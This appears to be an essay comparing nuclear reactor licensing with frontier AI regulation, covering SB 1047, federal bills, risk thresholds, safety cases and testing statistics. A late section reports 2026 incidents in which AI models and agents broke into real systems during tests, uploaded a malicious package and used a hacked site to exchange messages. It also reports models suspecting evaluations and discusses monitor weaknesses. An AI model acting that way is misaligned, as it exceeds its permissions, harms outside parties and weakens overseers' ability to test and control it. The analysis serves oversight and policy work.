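The largest proposal is the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. It would amend eight parts of the regulations, including the 1962 siting rule and Part 53, which had been in effect for only two months. The law firm Balch & Bingham's *NRC proposes changes to reactor licensing regs* (2026) lists the main changes. Siting criteria would become more flexible for different designs, renewed licenses could last longer, and plants could use uranium enriched above 5 percent.

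The important item on that list for design-basis analysis concerns Parts 50 and 52, where the NRC would drop some prescriptive requirements for applications and add acceptance criteria based on risk and performance. Depending on the criterion, a company might be able to defend a design with a risk estimate where it now has to follow a prescribed method. In September, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) described a proposed overhaul in similar terms and reported that it would cover existing plants as well as new applicants.

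According to POWER Magazine, the July proposal would keep "reasonable assurance" as the legal standard for the NRC's formal safety findings. But the agency presumes that a plant that complies with its regulations is safe enough, so if it relaxes a regulation that was making plants safer, a plant can meet the same legal standard with less protection than before.

The other July proposal concerns radiation doses from normal operation more than accidents. Companies must keep doses below fixed limits and also "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which means reducing them further where the effort is reasonable. According to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026), the proposal would remove the ALARA language but keep the limits. Those limits come from the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every dose, however small, adds a proportional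 risk of cancer.

The combination is a little awkward because, if the model is right, reducing doses below the limit still has some benefit. On the common estimate of 5 fatal cancers per 10,000 person-rem, someone who received the public limit of 0.1 rem every year would have an added annual risk of 1 in 20,000, which is 25 times the NRC's health objective for cancer. Actual doses near plants are far lower, and supporters can reasonably ask whether lowering them further is worth the money, but something other than the limit is keeping those doses low.

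Part 53 had already dropped a separate requirement to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). Campbell's *Navigating Nuclear* quotes the NRC's explanation that a reference to its general radiation protection rules was "sufficient". Three months later, the agency proposed removing ALARA from those rules too.

### Borrowing evidence from demonstration reactors

The order also tells the NRC to create a faster route to approval for designs that the Energy Department or the Defense Department has already tested. Both departments can authorize their own demonstration reactors without an NRC license. Under the order, the NRC should consider only the new risks that come with commercial use, not those the other departments have already addressed.

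The final rule of October 2026 is more careful than that. The NRC's notice explains that an applicant may cite an earlier authorization as evidence that a design can perform its safety functions. The applicant must identify how that evidence satisfies each NRC requirement it is meant to meet. It must also explain how the commercial plant still complies if anything has changed in:

- the design or the way it functions
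- the hazards it faces
- the site
- the assumptions behind the earlier safety review

The NRC received 136 comments on its April proposal. In response, it clarified that applicants remain responsible for meeting every legal requirement, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026). Headwaters Wire's *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026) describes the staff guidance that followed as a voluntary roadmap covering only some of the requirements.

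A commercial reactor could differ greatly from its demonstration version. Suppose a company runs a small demonstration reactor in the desert, then wants to build one beside a river with every dimension doubled. The larger core has eight times the volume and, at the same power density, eight times the decay heat, but the vessel has only four times the surface area through which to lose it. Passive cooling that worked easily in the desert may therefore be inadequate by the river, where the plant must also withstand floods. The AEC faced the problem of increased decay heat in the 1960s, when reactors became too large for it to assume that a containment would survive a melted core.

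A demonstration is most useful for answering questions about physics, because engineers can switch off the pumps, watch the temperature and compare it with their model. It provides almost no direct evidence about rare failures, since two years without a serious accident rule out only rates above 1.5 a year. A short run with a specially chosen crew also cannot show how well an ordinary company will maintain the plant in its thirtieth year.

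The arrangement also brings back the AEC's old conflict between promoting reactors and judging their safety, because the Energy Department inherited much of the AEC's development work. According to Newsroom America, the NRC has said it will evaluate the safety of each commercial project independently. The rule's wording supports this, because the applicant must still connect the evidence to the NRC's requirements, but it doesn't determine how closely reviewers will examine that connection under a tight deadline.

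### Less caution, or better-placed caution

Supporters of the changes argue that rules written for large water-cooled plants impose costs on other reactors without making them safer. White points out that long experience with those plants may have limited relevance to new ones. An assumption that is pessimistic for a water-cooled core could be irrelevant or optimistic for a sodium-cooled one, so some of the old caution may be misplaced. When the NRC announced the July proposal, its chairman, Ho Nieh, said it "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism", according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). NRC officials said the proposal could save the agency and the industry up to $1.86 billion. Officials also expect reviews under Part 53 to take 18 months or less.

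The objection is that the NRC would be reducing its margins where it has the least evidence. For emergency cooling, the NRC allowed realistic calculations only after experiments had shown how much margin the pessimistic ones contained. Developers of new reactors are asking the NRC to accept realistic calculations from the start. If they are wrong about a design, it may have no extra margin to absorb the error, and they may be building several copies before anyone finds out.

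The best answer to this objection is that a small reactor has less radioactive material to release. One with a hundredth of the fuel has roughly a hundredth of the fission products, so regulators can tolerate more uncertainty about how often it fails. This argument is good for very small reactors on suitable sites, but much weaker for a large plant, or for a dozen small reactors that share a building and could all lose cooling in the same earthquake. It does not justify relaxing rules for the existing fleet, which would have to be justified by the operating record and the experiments.

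Independent review matters more when the rules prescribe less, because more depends on someone noticing a bad assumption. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards has often done so, for example when it questioned in the 1960s whether containments could survive a core melt. In November 2026 the NRC announced that the committee would concentrate on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change. The first plant of a new type should still get a full review, but the fifth may not, even if it is the first of that type to be built on a floodplain.

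## How frontier AI policy has used these methods

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. Policymakers worry most about disasters that have never happened, in which someone uses a model to build a mass-casualty weapon or cripple essential infrastructure, or a model causes similar harm by acting on its own. A new type of reactor will run for decades once built, but AI companies release new models every few months, so a model may be obsolete before it has much of an operating record.

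People have compared AI with nuclear technology for years, usually with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Three of the review's four groups concern the early control of new technology, international security and international agreements. The fourth, domestic safety regulation, is relatively new and is the one that draws on reactor licensing.

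### Assurance or care

California nearly adopted one of the NRC's legal phrases. In 2024 its legislature debated Senate Bill 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the June text, described the covered models as so advanced that "they are not yet known to exist".

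Legislators changed the central test several times. LegiPlex, a bill-tracking service, shows the first of these changes:

| Version | What the developer had to do |
|---|---|
| Early text | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability, in order to exempt it from most duties |
| Later amendment | "Provide reasonable assurance" of the same thing |
| June 2024 | Write a safety plan that provides reasonable assurance that its models will not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
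| August 2024 | Take "reasonable care" to avoid producing such a model |

The June text defined reasonable assurance as less than "full certainty or practical certainty", much as the NRC understands it. The NRC has to make its own finding before a plant may run, but the California developer would mostly have judged its own work. A senior officer would have had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury no later than 30 days after the model's release. Starting in 2028, the developer would have needed an outside auditor's certificate beforehand.

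In August the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout. Reasonable care is the usual standard in negligence law and means the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. Calvin, who worked for one of the groups sponsoring the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that models can behave unexpectedly and that nobody could foresee every harm.

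The two phrases have different implications when nobody has yet invented a good test for some danger. A company that runs every test its competitors run may well have taken reasonable care, but it has little basis for assuring anyone that the danger is small. This is likely to be the normal situation for harms that have never happened.

There was still a good case for the change. A reactor owner can show reasonable assurance by complying with a large body of regulations, but no such body existed for AI in 2024. Developers might have found the June standard impossible to meet, or might have met it just by writing a document that expressed confidence. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), also kept a separate ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

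The August amendments weakened enforcement, though. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, the attorney general could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred, a change the AI company Anthropic had requested. Brookings also pointed out that existing law already required developers to take reasonable care, so the bill mostly clarified what that meant for them.

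The governor vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. Exactly a year later, California enacted a milder law. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, assess catastrophic risks and issue transparency reports, and a state office collects reports of serious incidents, according to AGORA's *California SB 53*. By October 2026, New York and Illinois had enacted similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Such laws help outsiders see what a company is doing, but they do not require a regulator to find a model safe enough before its release.

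### Who has to prove what

Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by early December 2026, but its proposals had become much stricter over the year. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, scaled to the size of the developer. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models.

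Trahan later revised the FRONTIER Act, and two stronger proposals appeared. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act began as an outline (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and became a discussion draft within about two weeks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

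| Proposal | Who tests the model | What stands between the model and release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government may block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | The developer needs approval |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the company | The model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary may block it |

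The difference matters most when nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous. The MONITOR Act keeps such a model off the market until the regulator is satisfied, which puts the burden on the developer, as reactor licensing puts it on the applicant. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to decide that the model was dangerous, so uncertainty would favor release. The SAFE AI Act falls between the two, and its effect would depend largely on its standards. If regulators came to presume that a compliant model was safe, as the NRC does with plants, a gap in the standards would help the developer.

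The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a proposed federal approval requirement, run by the Commerce Department's AI testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with releases. The institute also thought that, with only about five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from scratch.

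Supporters of private assessors think government rules would go out of date. Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He wants verifiers to compete and to be accountable for real-world results. But if a disaster is very rare, a careless verifier may look as good as a careful one for many years and cost less. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, favored placing "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies.

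An earlier paper, *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), recommended that regulators begin with broad principles, watch closely how companies apply them, and write more specific rules as they learn. It assumed that developers were best placed to invent safety practices but that developers' incentives did not match the public interest. The AEC similarly moved from case-by-case judgment in the 1950s to detailed cooling rules in 1974. By then it had also approved many large plants, which illustrates the danger of learning slowly while an industry grows quickly.

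The executive branch has meanwhile been screening models without a new statute. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that disclaimed any licensing requirement but called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. In the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of one of its own models at the government's request. The article calls the result a licensing system in practice.

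Companies and the public do not know what standard this system applies. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in November that officials would not disclose details. The NRC has never defined adequate protection either, but it publishes its regulations and decisions, and opponents can take it to court. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect put current practice into law. They also report that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

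Some proposals would move the burden the other way. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a leaked draft from Anthropic would make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

### Limits on risk

A legal standard can require low risk without setting a numerical limit. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, looked to other industries for numbers. In US aviation, a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's annual risk of death from a plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. The ACRS proposed this kind of upper limit and lower goal, but the NRC declined to adopt it.

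Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold that a company or regulator could use:

- A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. It is easy to measure but a very imperfect guide to danger, so they would use it only to pick out models for closer study.
- A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as helping a novice through a difficult step in making a weapon.
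- A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm.

The risk threshold is the most principled because it concerns harm directly, but estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend setting a risk threshold first, using it to help choose capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds. The NRC similarly used its health objectives as the basis for simpler guidelines on core damage and large releases.

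The calculation might go as follows, using invented numbers. A government decides that a model may add no more than 1 in 1,000 to the annual chance of a particular kind of biological attack succeeding. Analysts think ten groups a year will attempt one. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by no more than about 1 in 10,000. A company looks for a test result that corresponds to this increase and uses that result as the capability threshold.

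Almost all the difficulty is in the last step. An AI company has to guess how a score on a laboratory test translates into a group of criminals succeeding, whereas the NRC could use accident simulations to connect a large release of radioactive material with deaths near the plant. Koessler and colleagues also warn that a numerical limit may encourage companies to produce low risk estimates, and they think regulators have a better claim than companies to decide how much risk society should accept.

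In 2024, 16 companies committed at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. They could base the thresholds on capabilities, risk estimates or other measures, and those with thresholds had mostly chosen capabilities. Companies that sign the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) similarly agree to define risk tiers in terms of capabilities, and may add risk estimates.

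### Arguments that a system is safe enough

A company that stays below its thresholds still has to explain why that makes its model safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that it do so in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear and aviation regulators already use safety cases. An independent reviewer examines the argument and assumes the system is unsafe unless the developer shows otherwise.

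Buhl and colleagues sketched one for a chatbot open to the public. It has four parts:

1. The scope describes the model, its safeguards and who may use it.
2. The objective is a limit on risk. In the sketch, the chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below 1 in 10 million a year.
3. The argument is that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried, because it lacks certain dangerous capabilities.
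4. The evidence includes test results, expert opinions on which capabilities matter, and reports from outsiders hired to find weaknesses.

The Reactor Safety Study estimated that a hundred reactors together had about a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident with 1,000 early deaths. Ten AI systems that just met the limit would together have the same annual chance of such an event. Confirming from experience that a system meets the limit would take about 30 million years of use without one.

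The third part avoids the problem in the same way as deterministic analysis. The analyst assumes that the model attempts something terrible and checks that it would fail, without estimating how likely the attempt is. The argument is attractive as long as the model is too weak to succeed. Buhl and colleagues allow a margin for better tools, better prompts and further training after release, and require a new safety case once improvements use it up.

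For more capable models, developers must instead argue that safeguards will work or that the model will not misuse its abilities. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of such models reliably. In 2025, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues worked through part of the problem in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Their hypothetical developer measures how much effort testers need to get around its safeguards, then estimates how many real criminals that much effort would deter.

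Critics in other industries say that safety cases can give false assurance, because a good one is hard to write and hard to review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. The clearest benefit of a safety case is that a reviewer can find the weakest step in the argument. A developer that only lists completed tests does not have to explain why those tests are enough.

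### Probabilities for attacks

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to list an AI system's hazards, trace how each could lead to harm in society, and record the uncertainty in every estimate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applied a related approach to cybercrime.

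Barrett and colleagues built nine models of cyberattacks. They divided each attack into steps taken from a public catalog of hackers' techniques, then estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they tried, how often they succeeded and how much damage they did. The probabilities came mainly from the judgment of human experts, who gave estimates over several rounds, and of language models simulating more experts. Both estimated what AI systems' scores on hacking tests meant for real attacks. A Monte Carlo calculation then combined the estimates, as in the Reactor Safety Study.

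A modest improvement at each step of an attack can more than double the number of successful attacks, as this example with invented figures shows. Criminals make 200 attempts a year at a five-step attack, and each step succeeds 60 percent of the time. If the steps are independent, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent, which gives about 16 successful attacks a year. If AI raises the success rate of each step to 70 percent, the probability rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, which gives about 34.

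If instead skilled criminals complete every step and unskilled ones complete none, the same percentages give 120 successful attacks without AI and 140 with it, an increase of only a sixth. In this example, assuming that the steps are independent makes the total look smaller and AI's contribution look larger. The analyst has to know how the steps depend on one another to estimate either the total or the effect of AI. Reactor analysts had the same difficulty with common-cause failures.

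Cybercrime is a good subject for such a model because people can count the attacks and add up the losses. An analyst can therefore check the starting point against records, even if the effect of the next AI system is a guess. There are hardly any records of attacks with engineered viruses, so experts would have to estimate almost every number. Using language models as the experts saves time, but consulting several copies of one model is much closer to consulting one expert than a panel.

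### What clean tests prove

Experts' guesses would matter less if companies could simply test a model often enough. AI has an advantage over reactors here, because a company can run thousands of tests at once and nobody has to build a plant for each. By the 3/N rule, though, even a perfect result leaves room for many failures when a million people use the model:

| Test runs with no failure | Highest rate still possible, at 95% confidence | Failures allowed at a million runs a day |
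|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 a day |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 a day |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3 a day |
| 1.1 billion | 1 in 365 million | 1 a year |

To rule out more than one failure a year, the company has to run the model in tests as many times as its customers would in three years, without a failure. It also has to recognize failures, which is easy if the model prints a forbidden recipe but much harder if it adds a subtle flaw to a large program.

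In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues developed a way to estimate risks that tests may not reveal directly. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so they estimated the chance that each query would produce a particular harmful answer. Even a very small chance can be measurable when every answer the testers have seen was harmless. The highest chance in a set of queries rose in a regular way as they added more queries, so they could fit the trend in a small set and extend it to a set up to about a thousand times larger.

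Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the worst of 1,000 test queries produces the harmful answer once in 100,000 tries. If the worst query's chance of producing it grows fivefold whenever the number of queries grows tenfold, the worst of a million queries should produce it about once in 800 tries. A company that looked only at the answers to its first 1,000 queries would probably not have seen the harmful answer.

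Hydrologists use the same branch of statistics to estimate floods higher than any on record. In both fields, the method works only if the future resembles the sample. A new use for the AI model, or a group of people searching for bad queries, can produce cases that don't follow the trend.

### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026 regulators gained something closer to an accident record when Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9 in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their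 surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt to hide what they did.

Meta confirmed a similar intrusion, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and so did Google, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Irwin's *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (2026) describes two incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. One group of agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Another group had broken into a German website in May and used it to exchange messages.

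These events fit the definition of a precursor well. They did far less damage than a critical harm would, but several layers of protection had failed. In the Anthropic cases, the test network was not isolated, the models did not stop when the evidence suggested that the targets were real, and the targets' defenses did not keep the models out. The first failure was an ordinary human mistake, like those maintenance crews made at Salem.

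Under the NRC's method, an analyst would estimate how likely the rest of the path was. Suppose a company runs 100,000 hacking tests a year and four end in a real intrusion. If 1 in 1,000 such intrusions would cause a critical harm, the annual chance is 0.4 percent. The analyst can get the first two numbers from the company's records. Minarick and Kukielka used the failure rates of pumps and valves to estimate the reactor equivalent of the third. Nobody has comparable data on how often an AI intrusion leads to a critical harm, so for now the list of failed layers is more useful than any final probability.

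Companies will also want to leave these incidents out of future estimates once they have corrected the configuration. EPRI made the same argument about the faulty relays at Kahl, and the NRC staff replied that other faults might remain. That reply is stronger here because several companies made similar mistakes in a single year.

The main weakness is in AI incident reporting. Minarick and Kukielka had thousands of event reports because utilities had to file them. The German break-in happened in May, but the public learned of it from Reuters on September 4. OpenAI officials had known for weeks and "kept it under wraps", according to the Reuters report that Irwin quotes. SB 1047 would have required developers to report an incident within 72 hours of learning about it. Incidents would have included a model's unrequested autonomous behavior if it raised the risk of critical harm.

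California's 2025 law is narrower because, as enacted, it counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. A regulator looking for precursors needs reports of near misses, which are most useful before anyone gets hurt. Hatz describes Ortega's proposal that developers decide in advance which events they will report, which would at least stop them from deciding after an embarrassing event.

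The incidents had more effect on Congress than years of risk estimates. A House bill reported in July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to slow, suspend or stop them (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu 2026, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*). In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other organizations cited the summer's incidents in a letter asking the Senate for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits (ARI 2026).

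### Does the comparison hold?

Hatz collects critics' objections to nuclear analogies: AI is software with thousands of uses, private companies control it, it changes very fast, and people disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even if AI does not closely resemble nuclear technology. It can supply concepts, warn against methods that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Finding out why a nuclear rule would not work for AI is also useful.

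That is a fair defense of studying nuclear history, but a regulator who borrows a method also needs its assumptions to hold for AI. The 3/N rule, for example, is valid only if the tests are representative of real use. Four differences between reactors and AI models make such assumptions harder to satisfy.

#### Models that suspect a test

An AI model, unlike a valve, might behave better because an inspector is watching. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96 percent of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

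If a model passed all 10,000 tests but suspected a test in 96 percent of them, only 400 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. The upper bound on its failure rate in that condition is 3/400, or 0.75 percent. At a million unsuspecting runs a day, this allows up to 7,500 failures a day, compared with 300 if all 10,000 tests counted.

This is a pessimistic reading, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would. Testers can also make their tests more realistic, or study what the model does in ordinary use. But realism is hard to improve indefinitely, and studying ordinary use reveals a failure only after it has happened. The Anthropic break-ins are a further complication, because those models had been told they were in a simulation and caused real trouble partly because they did not question it enough. A model that always assumed its actions were real would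 be safer in that respect, and easier to test.

#### Copies with the same fault

Reactors of one type share some parts, but each has its own crew, site and history. A popular AI model runs as many identical copies. If one copy responds badly to a certain request, the others probably will too, so a fault can appear everywhere on the same day. Using a second copy to check the first adds much less protection than it seems, because both can share the same fault, as identical relays did at Kahl. A monitor from a different developer should be better, though the two companies may train on much of the same text.

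Identical copies are also easier to repair. Utilities took years to install the equipment that the NRC ordered after Salem, whereas an AI company can correct a model on its own computers for all its customers at once. But if the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the old version. SB 1047's shutdown requirement therefore covered only the copies under the developer's control.

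#### People who look for the failure

The NRC left sabotage out of its safety goals, but preventing deliberate misuse is much of the purpose of AI policy. A low failure rate also protects less against attackers than against ordinary users. If a harmful answer appears once in a million random attempts, an ordinary user will almost certainly never see it, but an attacker who automates a million attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting it and can then share the request that worked.

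The best reply is to measure how much effort an attack takes instead of how often attacks happen, as Clymer and colleagues do. Regulators can also specify an attacker's skills and resources and require the developer to show that its safeguards hold against that attacker. The NRC already takes this approach to physical security at reactors. This is another use of deterministic analysis, and someone still has to decide which attackers are credible.

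#### Harm without an inventory

The Brookhaven team could put a rough upper limit on the damage from a reactor accident because a core contains a limited amount of radioactive material. No comparable quantity limits what an AI model might do. Its effects depend on who uses it, what tools it has and how many copies are running, all of which can change after testing.

This makes insurance difficult too. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses nuclear liability law as a model for AI and proposes that developers remain responsible for harm caused by others if the developers' security was inadequate. It notes that the 1957 insurance law limits what the nuclear industry has to pay but doesn't limit the harm an accident can do. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Liability gives companies a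 reason to be careful, but they can't pay for damage that exceeds their assets.

Several proposals try to create an artificial limit. California's bill and the European Union's AI Act both use the amount of training computation to decide which models need more attention, somewhat as the AEC used a reactor's power to calculate distances. Computation is a poor measure of what a model can do, however, unlike power, which was a good measure of the fission products in a core. A company can limit the harm more directly by restricting an agent's access to passwords, money and the internet, if the restrictions work better than they did in the 2026 tests.

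The SAFE AI Act would go further and let CAISI require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. The AEC had no such rule in the 1960s, when it licensed plants several times larger than any with an operating record. But Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but would have to decide when to use that power before most of the new standards and tests existed. Staff of the California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had warned in a bill analysis that if capabilities jump suddenly, waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or make it too late to limit the harm.
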